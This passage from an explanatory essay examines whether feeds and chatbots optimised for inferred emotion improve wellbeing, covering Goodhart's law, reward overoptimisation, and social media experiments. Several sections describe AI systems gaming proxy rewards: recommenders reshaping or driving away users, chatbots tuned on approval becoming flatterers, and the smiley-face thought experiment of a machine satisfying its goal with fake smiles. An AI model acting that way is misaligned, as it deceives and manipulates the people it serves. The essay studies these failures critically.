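The system can also earn a reward by turning restless scrolling, which counts as "stressed", into steady viewing, so the labels aren't identical to total engagement. Steady viewing may be a better way to use an app, and people who watch steadily may feel better. The simulation can't test either idea, because its users have no feelings apart from their labels. Jain and colleagues call the labels noisy approximations of true emotions and say they used simulated users because large real-world datasets linking emotion and engagement were lacking. They propose involving people in future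 evaluations.

### Checking the labels

Developers who claim that a system like this improves people's mood should say what they checked its emotion labels against, ideally what the same people said they felt at the time. They should also have tested the software on people it hadn't learned from, and shown that it does better than guessing each person's usual mood. Before using a heart reaction to train a chatbot, they should be able to say what they checked it against too.

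A company with millions of users could properly check the emotions its system infers by asking a few thousand of those users how they feel. Agreement with raters, national polls or the system's own activity logs is not a substitute for this check.

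## Why a measure that tracks wellbeing can fail as a target

Suppose a company has asked thousands of its users how they feel, and their answers agree well with the emotions its software inferred. The company still doesn't know whether a feed that raises the inferred scores will make anyone feel better, because it checked the scores only on people using the existing feed. Once the score becomes the target, the ranking software will favor whatever raises it, including things no user had encountered when the company checked.

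### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each could affect a company that tunes its feed to make users' posts more positive.

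Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the company tries many versions of its feed and keeps the one with the most positive posts, that version is probably better than average, but it probably also benefited from luck, such as the national football team winning the week it was tested. Its users are therefore probably less happy than the score suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to deal with, because a statistician can estimate in advance how much to discount a high score.

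Extremal Goodhart happens when a system moves outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the measure and wellbeing. People who watch a few funny videos a day might write more cheerful posts than people who watch none, and also feel better. If their feeds showed nothing but funny videos, their posts could keep getting more cheerful long after their moods stopped improving. This failure is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary use reveal little about it.

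In causal Goodhart, the system changes the measure without changing what it was meant to track. People who have recently seen their friends tend to be happy and to post group photos. If the app prompts everyone to post old group photos, more photos will appear, but nobody will have seen more of their friends.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. Once video creators notice that the feed promotes videos with cheerful comments, they can offer a prize for the most cheerful comment. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

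### Comparing people and comparing actions

Most of the evidence for inferred affect comes from comparing people, places or days. A system that chooses what to show people has to compare the actions it could take. An inferred affect score is a good guide to that choice only if the actions that raise the score most also tend to improve wellbeing most.

Write a person's score as S = W + b, where W is their wellbeing and b is everything else that affects the score, such as their vocabulary, the subjects they write about and the software's mistakes. An action can change both parts. If U is the change in the score, V the change in wellbeing and e the change in everything else, then:

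U = V + e

Suppose W and b are unrelated across people, and V and e are unrelated across actions. Writing sd for the standard deviation, the correlations between score and wellbeing are:

across people: sd(W) / √(sd(W)² + sd(b)²)

across actions: sd(V) / √(sd(V)² + sd(e)²)

The two formulas have no quantity in common. Health, money and love make people's wellbeing differ a great deal, and a feed can't do much about any of them, but it can easily influence what people write about. If W has a standard deviation of 2 and b has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation across people is high, at 0.89. If V has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation across actions is only 0.45.

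Netflix has met a version of this problem in its experiments. According to *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), one of its short-term measures correlates highly with a long-term one across users, which exaggerates the apparent correlation between the effects of product changes on the two. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic viewers, both measures will be higher in that group, even if the tested change affects neither.

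Suppose the company tries 1,000 policies, meaning rules for choosing what to show, and keeps the one that raises the score most. The average policy changes nothing. As before, V and e are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2, so U has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning policy raises the score by about 7.2.

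*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for how much of such a gain is real. With normal errors, the real fraction is the variance of the true quantity divided by the total variance, here 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. The winning policy therefore improves wellbeing by about 1.4. This is well below the 7.2 the company might have expected, but its users are still better off.

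They may not be if V and e are correlated. Let r be the correlation between them across policies. The covariance between the score change and the wellbeing change is the variance of V plus the covariance of V and e, which comes to 1 + 2r. The expected change in wellbeing for a policy that raises the score by U is:

U × (1 + 2r) / (5 + 4r)

This is negative when r is below −0.5, so choosing policies with higher scores then lowers wellbeing on average.

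| Correlation between V and e | Rise in the score of the best of 1,000 policies | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| −0.25 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 5.6 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 4.3 | −1.4 |

In general, the threshold is −sd(V)/sd(e). If the feed could change how people write ten times as easily as it could change their wellbeing, a correlation of −0.1 would cancel the benefit.

A negative correlation is plausible because some actions raise the score while doing harm. Hiding sad posts makes the remaining posts look happier, but stops friends from finding out who needs help. Other actions probably raise both the score and wellbeing. A feed that helped people make friends would improve their moods and give them pleasant things to write about.

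### When a few errors are enormous

The example depends on the bell curves, which make extreme errors very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how the correlation between a measure and a goal changes among the options that score highest on the measure. With independent normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible, it can become negative. They roughly estimate that, in this case, even a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal could become counterproductive if a system narrowed its selection beyond the top 49% of options.

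Suppose one of the 1,000 policies contains a button that posts "Happy birthday!" to all of a user's contacts, which adds 50 to the score whatever the rest of the policy does. This policy will easily score highest, but its expected effect on wellbeing is zero. A company that tested ten of the policies would have a 99% chance of missing it, and its highest-scoring policy would raise wellbeing by about 0.7. Testing all 1,000 would therefore leave users worse off than testing ten.

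*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If the errors are independent of the true benefit and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average benefit of the options above a threshold returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises, so extreme selection does no better or worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that extreme selection can do unlimited harm if the largest errors tend to occur where the true benefit is worst.

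### How a score can rise when nobody is better off

Language is the easiest thing for a feed to change. If cheerful posts reach more people, users will learn to write them, much as job applicants learn to sound enthusiastic. They can do this without being dishonest, by writing about the better half of their day.

People may also stop posting complaints. If a post about a bad week reaches three people and a post about lunch reaches 300, someone having a bad week may post about lunch or say nothing. The average positivity of posts goes up in either case. A company can't distinguish these users from contented ones from their posts alone.

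The average mood of an app's users can also rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 80 users have an average mood of 7 out of 10 and another 20 have an average mood of 3. The overall average is 6.2. If the 20 unhappy users delete the app, the average rises to 7.0 although nobody's mood has changed. The company could prevent this by continuing to count everyone who was there at the start. But people who have left no longer produce posts or viewing logs, so the company would have to contact them and ask how they are.

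A feed could also lower users' standards by showing them mostly people who are worse off, until their own jobs and friendships seemed good enough. Unlike in the other cases, users may really feel better. A hedonist would count that as a gain, while an objective-list theorist would ask whether the jobs and friendships had improved.

A company could use a private survey to detect when cheerful writing or a lack of complaints did not reflect people's moods. If it also surveyed former users, it could detect the effect of departures. The survey would miss lowered standards, because users would answer by those same standards. To detect those, the company would need to ask about things like how often people see their friends or how well they sleep.

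### The surrogate test in medicine

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a treatment prevents deaths, so they predict its effect from a surrogate, a measure they can observe sooner. In the 1980s, extra heartbeats seemed a good surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack, because patients who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats without good evidence that this prevented deaths.

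The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice of using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. All of them had had a heart attack within the past two years and had at least six extra beats an hour, and doctors had confirmed that a drug suppressed those beats before the comparison began. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. Their risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

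Patients with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death, but these drugs reduced the beats and increased the deaths. The drugs must have affected the heart in some way that the beat count didn't capture. In the notation above, U looked good because the drugs improved the measure, while V was negative.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to avoid such mistakes. *Informed decision-making* gives his definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To check this, researchers ask whether the surrogate predicts the outcome and whether it captures the treatment's whole effect. If it does, then once they know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help them predict the risk.

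A company could apply the same idea to inferred affect by randomly assigning users to the old feed or a new one, inferring their affect, and also asking them how they feel. If people on the new feed with a score of 60 report feeling worse than people on the old feed with the same score, the new feed has changed something other than mood that raises the score. Users with the same score on the two feeds might also differ for other reasons, so the company should compare the two groups' overall survey answers as well.

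*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* criticises Prentice's standard as probably unrealistic, since almost no surrogate captures an entire effect. Later statisticians have looked for surrogates that are good enough. The heart-drug result was also specific to the drugs and patients in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied it too broadly to other heart conditions. A measure of affect might likewise be reliable for changes to the order of posts but misleading for changes to the rules on who can comment.

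### Systems that change the people they measure

A recommender can raise its score by changing what it shows or by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that predicts what users will click. The system can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also if their clicks become easier to predict or if the unpredictable users leave.

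Krueger and colleagues tested which training methods make a system take the second option. In one simple test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction for any single round is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to make the next round easier.

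Programs with ordinary training passed the test, but many failed when the researchers added a second layer of training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel and copies of the most successful regularly replace the least successful. Nobody had changed the goal or told the program to influence the numbers. The second layer selected copies based on results over a longer period, so it favoured those that happened to influence the numbers.

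In a simulated news feed, the same second layer made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, it can't show how much this happens on real platforms. They also tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between separate groups of users, so that no program stayed with a group long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

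Reinforcement learning credits a system for later results, which gives it a more direct incentive to influence people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed most users towards the same narrow set of preferences. One that optimized only for users' immediate choices did this too, but less strongly.

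Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating such effects before releasing a recommender. Their method compares how much people like its choices with how much they would have liked the same choices if their preferences had developed without its influence. They approximate having no recommender with one that shows items at random. A system can then lose points for large differences. This would also penalise some good changes, such as a user discovering jazz, and somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of harmful influence on preferences in practice.

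A system that maximised inferred affect would have similar incentives. It could encourage tastes that are easy to satisfy or make users more dependent on it to cheer them up. A reward for emotional recovery, like the one in Jain and colleagues' simulated feed, needs an equal penalty for falls in mood. Otherwise, a user who keeps sinking and recovering will bring the system more reward than one who stays cheerful.

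### The argument about smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal to train AI on inferred emotion. He suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into much more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy. Hibbard thought such machines would love all humans, but he warned against simply maximising average happiness, because a machine might then learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

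Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, thought the basic idea was dangerous too. In an objection that Hibbard quoted in a 2003 email, Yudkowsky argued that vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy faces would satisfy the machine's goal, and that the machine would appear to work well until it could replace people with the mannequins. In a 2006 draft book chapter, he asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

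Hibbard replied by email (2006) that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human happiness better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

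Yudkowsky's second reply (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell happy people from smile-shaped objects, but said this was different from classifying them as people would want. Suppose engineers train the recogniser with pictures of smiling people as good examples and pictures of cats and boats as bad ones. The rule "a happy person" fits these examples, and so does the rule "anything shaped like a smile". The examples don't determine which rule the machine will learn, and the difference may not matter until the machine can manufacture smile-shaped things. Greater intelligence would help it see that the two rules differ, but wouldn't necessarily make it reward itself according to the one its makers meant.

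By then Hibbard had changed the proposal. The machine would keep updating its definition of happiness by checking whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then make tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard had also suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, to remove any incentive to kill unhappy people. If a feed company copied this idea and counted everyone who left as maximally unhappy, its system would have a strong incentive to stop people from leaving.

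The smiley-face story makes the problem sound sillier than it is. Hibbard was right that a very capable machine would not confuse a drawing with a person, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, knowing the difference doesn't change what the machine is rewarded for. The problem remains even if the machine recognises smiles perfectly, because people can be made to smile with drugs, flattery, or a phone that won't unlock until they do.

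AI has since become much better at judging such cases. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a LessWrong post, discusses whether arguments like Yudkowsky's need revising because GPT-4 seemed to follow human directions and act within moral constraints fairly well. A language model today would certainly classify a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces as something Hibbard did not want. A system that used such a model as its judge would therefore be much safer than one that counted smiles. But the judge's score would also be a proxy, and training a system to raise it could still produce cases that the judge gets wrong.

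### When an imperfect proxy still helps

In the example with 1,000 policies and independent errors, choosing by an imperfect score improved wellbeing by 1.4. A perfect measure would have improved it by about 3.2, and choosing at random would have gained nothing on average. Defenders of inferred affect can reasonably call this a good result for a cheap measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation doesn't justify maximising a proxy, but it also says that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse.

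Medicine has surrogates that work. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) calls high blood pressure a well-accepted one. Lowering it has no immediate benefit for patients, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug only had to lower blood pressure. Researchers trusted the measure because they had repeatedly changed it and found that the outcome changed too. They had no such evidence for the extra heartbeats.

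Technology companies can collect similar evidence from their own experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses 307 experiments on a recommender system to choose short-term measures that predict a long-term one. A proxy scores well if the measured effect on the proxy in an experiment correlates closely with the true effect on the long-term outcome, and badly if it moves in the wrong direction or is too noisy to show an effect. This test is much closer to what a designer needs than a correlation across users.

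A company doesn't have to rely on the proxy alone either. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes how Netflix combines a proxy with the real outcome, which the company can observe but which usually changes too little to detect in a small experiment. The combined measure is:

a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the real outcome

The weight a is larger when the proxy has been a good guide in past experiments, and smaller when the current experiment is big enough to measure the real outcome well. In Chou's simulations, this weighting led to better decisions than using either measure alone. Netflix's real outcome is a business one, such as whether people keep their subscriptions. A company that cared about wellbeing could use survey answers as the real outcome and inferred affect as the proxy.

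These methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. This is reasonable when engineers propose a few changes at a time for ordinary reasons, but much less so when software searches for whatever raises the proxy, because the changes it finds will tend to be unusual.

Gao and colleagues, whose rule gave the one-fifth share, measured how far such a search can go before it does harm. They used a large AI model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model's replies to please a smaller model. At first, the large model liked the replies more too. With further optimisation, the small model's scores kept rising but the large model's scores fell. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the best, the large model's score followed the formula:

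true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimised replies have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the small model. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Bigger imitators and more training data generally raised the peak. Because the judge was also a model, the experiment can't give the exact peak for human judgement. But developers have seen a similar rise and fall when chatbots trained on users' approval became flatterers.

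The small model's score was still rising when the true score began to fall, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. A company would need another measure of wellbeing to find the peak. If it used inferred affect to choose among five feeds its engineers had designed and then surveyed the people who got the winning one, it would run little risk and could learn something. If it let software generate and test new feeds continuously, it would have to keep surveying people for as long as the software ran.

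## What changing social media feeds does to words, moods and life satisfaction

The third premise, that the link between traces and wellbeing still holds when a system acts on it, needs evidence from experiments. Researchers have run several that changed what people saw on social media, but they measured different outcomes. Some counted the emotion words people wrote, others asked people how they felt, and one team also asked how satisfied people were with their lives. A change to a feed can affect one of these without affecting the others.

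### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the posts in the feeds of 689,003 users to test whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

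The researchers ran two experiments at the same time. In one, software hid posts that contained at least one word from LIWC's positive list, and in the other, posts with at least one negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the person, of being hidden whenever that person loaded the feed. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

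Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotion words in participants' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points.

These effects are tiny. A drop of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every 1,000, and the average participant would have taken about five weeks to write 1,000 words. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person whose feed had lost positive posts would have about a 50.6% chance of using a smaller share of positive words than a randomly chosen person in the control group. Kramer and colleagues anticipated this objection, pointing out that even their smallest effect would amount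 to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

Kramer and colleagues also concluded that friends' emotions influence people's moods, which goes further than their data. They counted emotion words, which are a poor guide to feelings, and didn't ask participants how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week might hold back a cheerful post out of tact. They argued that people weren't simply copying what they read, because hiding negative posts also led people to use more positive words. But tact could explain that too, since good news is easier to share when fewer friends are complaining.

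People also wrote less when they saw fewer emotional posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their control group, so the change affected how much text there was to score as well as its tone.

### The dispute over consent

The participants didn't know they were in an experiment. Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

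After people questioned this, PNAS, the journal that had published the paper, added a notice in July 2014. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish and accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal policy on research with human subjects. But Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

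Facebook tests changes to its feed all the time, but in half of this test the researchers hid friends' good news to see whether people would become more negative. Facebook chose participants by user ID, so they presumably included people who were already depressed.

A feed that optimised for inferred emotion would raise the same problem for as long as it ran. To learn which content makes people feel better and which makes them feel worse, it would have to show them both kinds.

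### How Twitter's choices made readers feel

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people directly how tweets made them feel. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which is roughly what an unranked feed would contain.

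Participants read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated how happy, angry, sad and anxious the author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and somewhat more anxiety and sadness. Milli and colleagues had predicted that these tweets would still leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms tend to keep the ranking changes that bring people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported more anger, anxiety and sadness.

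A company would have judged its algorithm good for users if it had asked only about happiness, and bad for them if it had asked only about anger. A single score running from unpleasant to pleasant might have shown very little change, because the increases in happiness and anger would partly have cancelled out. This is a practical reason to follow the OECD's advice to measure positive and negative feelings separately.

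When asked, users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, and its selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, though it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics.

Participants rated their immediate reactions to single tweets. Each of them read tweets from both feeds, mixed together, so the audit can't show whether an hour with the ranked feed would leave someone in a worse mood than an hour with the unranked one.

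### Moving hostile political posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's real X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model screened for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw at the start.

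For seven days, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down some people's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added more. The control groups' feeds stayed as they were. In short questionnaires placed among the posts, people rated how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower than the control group did (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.7) and their sadness 3.7 points lower (0.9 to 6.4). People who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

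This is good evidence that a feed can change what people feel, but the effect seems to have been brief. When Piccardi and colleagues asked afterwards about the emotions people associated with the past week's social media, they found no significant differences between the groups. The position of the questionnaires may partly explain this. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, a questionnaire appeared just after the place where X had put a hostile post, so people in the control group, unlike those in the other group, had often just read one when they answered.

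Attitudes towards the other party still differed when the experiment ended. People who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards its supporters on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

A system could therefore learn different things depending on the period over which the company measures users' mood. A system rewarded for their mood while they scroll would learn to move hostile posts down the feed, but doing so might not raise its reward if mood were measured over the whole week.

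### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Researchers can also study a feed's effects on people by taking it away. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) offered 580 Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They compared these users with 1,081 people who would have accepted that price but didn't get the offer. Both groups replied to short daily text messages about their mood during the experiment and later answered questions about the past four weeks.

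Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger experiment, before the 2020 US presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of these users to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, they asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, but did not ask about life satisfaction.

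The table gives the improvement from deactivating in standard deviations, so a positive number for depression means less depression.

| Outcome | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 | – | – |
| Happiness, past four weeks | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Depression, past four weeks | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Anxiety, past four weeks | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
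| Happiness, daily text messages | 0.01 to 0.06 | – | – |

In 2018, leaving Facebook had the largest effect on life satisfaction and the smallest on the text message measures, which come closest to capturing how people felt at the time. The text message results were not statistically significant. If these differences are real, leaving Facebook improved people's view of their lives more than their moods, and a company that measured only momentary mood would have missed much of the benefit. But with 1,661 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

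The 2020 estimates are smaller and more precise. When Allcott and colleagues combined the three emotions into one index, leaving Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this effect was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

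Effects on some people can be larger than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.11, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. In interviews after the 2018 experiment, one participant described feeling more content and less stressed, while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people.

The results also depend on what people did instead. In 2018, participants reported spending more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. In 2020, the researchers tracked app use on some participants' phones. About three quarters of the time people saved on Facebook went to other apps, as did practically all of the time saved on Instagram. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube rather than with life offline.

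The median Facebook user in 2018 wanted about $100 to give up the platform for four weeks, based on a sample that Allcott and colleagues weighted to resemble Facebook's users. Yet about 80% of those who gave it up thought that doing so had been good for them. An economist relying on revealed preference would conclude that they had lost something valuable, but their answers to the wellbeing questions suggest a small gain.

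These experiments also show that correlations can mislead. In the 2018 data, people who used Facebook more had lower wellbeing, and the relationship was about three times as strong as the effect the experiment found. Lonely or depressed people may simply spend more time on Facebook. In the 2020 data, comparing different users, or the same users at different times, erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes suggested harm where the experiment had found a benefit, or the reverse.

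The deactivation results also help interpret the contagion experiment. Suppose that hiding positive posts changed people's words only by changing their moods. In earlier studies, the correlation between emotion words and reported feelings was about 0.1 to 0.2, so lowering someone's mood by one standard deviation should lower their use of positive words by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. To produce the observed drop of 0.02, moods would have had to fall by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is at least as large as any effect on feelings in the table. It seems implausible that missing some friends' posts for a week would matter as much as leaving Facebook altogether. This suggests that the experiment changed people's writing more than their feelings, though the calculation is rough because correlations between people may not describe changes within one person.

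### Five alternative feeds over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of improving social media feeds with 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension altered people's feeds on all three platforms from September 2024 to February 2025.

Two of the five ranking programs favoured posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning, and one also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

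Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about the past two weeks. It asks how often people felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interested them. Most of this is remembered affect, and none of it is a judgement about life as a whole.

They measured polarization by how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how much more comfortable they were with having friends in their own party. A separate index covered people's experiences on the platforms, such as making a meaningful connection, learning something useful or seeing something that affected them badly. The table gives the average effect of the five programs in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

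| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |

The new feeds made people slightly less hostile to their opponents but made their experience of social media slightly worse. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The program that added news had the largest effect on both polarization (−0.044) and experiences (−0.068). Stray and colleagues aren't sure why experiences got worse, but they note that negative news can cause negative emotions. A company would keep this program if it cared most about polarization, but drop it if it relied on users' reported experiences.

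Time spent also changed differently across platforms, falling by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rising by 19 on X.

The interval for wellbeing is narrow enough that an average improvement as large as the 0.060 from leaving Facebook in 2020 is unlikely. However, the extension worked only on computers, where the typical participant had been spending just a few minutes a day on Facebook, and only about half of the participants completed a later survey. The teams also designed the programs to reduce polarization or spread news, so the result doesn't show that a feed designed to improve wellbeing would fail.

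Stray and colleagues also asked people in their feeds whether the platform was making them feel angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect, but received too few answers to tell whether this contradicts the drop in anger that Piccardi and colleagues found.

### What a feed that maximised inferred affect would add

None of these experiments tested a feed that learned to maximise inferred affect. The programs hid or moved posts using rules that researchers had written in advance, such as pushing down hostile posts, and didn't adjust to how people reacted. A system that searched for whatever raised a mood score could have much larger effects, for better or worse.

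The experiments also changed the feeds of relatively few people at a time, while everyone else on the platform posted as usual. If a whole platform changed its feed, creators would adapt what they posted. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect on polarization. If the feed were designed to improve a mood score, creators' adaptation could also make the score less accurate.

These results give a company a rough scale for judging such a feed's effects, though they can't predict them. Leaving Facebook for weeks improved people's reported feelings by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and five carefully designed feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing. If a new ranking system raised inferred affect by half a standard deviation, the company should suspect that most of the increase came from changes in how people wrote or in who was still posting. A defender could reply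 that today's feeds are far from the best possible ones, so a much better feed might do more for people than having no feed at all. That may be true, but the company would need to ask its users to find out.

These studies did not compare inferred and reported feelings in the same people before and after a feed changed. Kramer and colleagues analyzed people's words but did not ask how they felt, while the later experiments relied on what people reported. Stray and colleagues collected both their participants' answers about wellbeing and about 1.2 million posts and comments they wrote. Someone could score those posts for emotion and check whether the scores rose under any of the five programs. Because average wellbeing barely changed, a clear rise would suggest that the scores respond to the feed even when people feel no better.

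## What happens when chatbots are tuned to please

A feed chooses among posts other people have written, but a chatbot writes everything its user reads, so training can push it much further towards whatever raises its score. This makes chatbots the hardest test of the third premise. Developers have already trained them on heart reactions, thumbs-up ratings and the emotions of simulated users. Other researchers have asked people how they were doing after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but they mostly studied chatbots that weren't trained to raise users' moods.

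### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to earn more of these hearts. A heart expresses emotion, so this is close to optimising for inferred emotion, although a heart concerns one reply rather than a person's mood.

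Meta's researchers chose hearts because they were common enough, clearly positive and correlated with user retention, which is a form of engagement. When the share of replies that new users gave a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The corresponding figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. The correlation compares different users, and enthusiastic people probably give more hearts and return more often whatever the chatbot writes.

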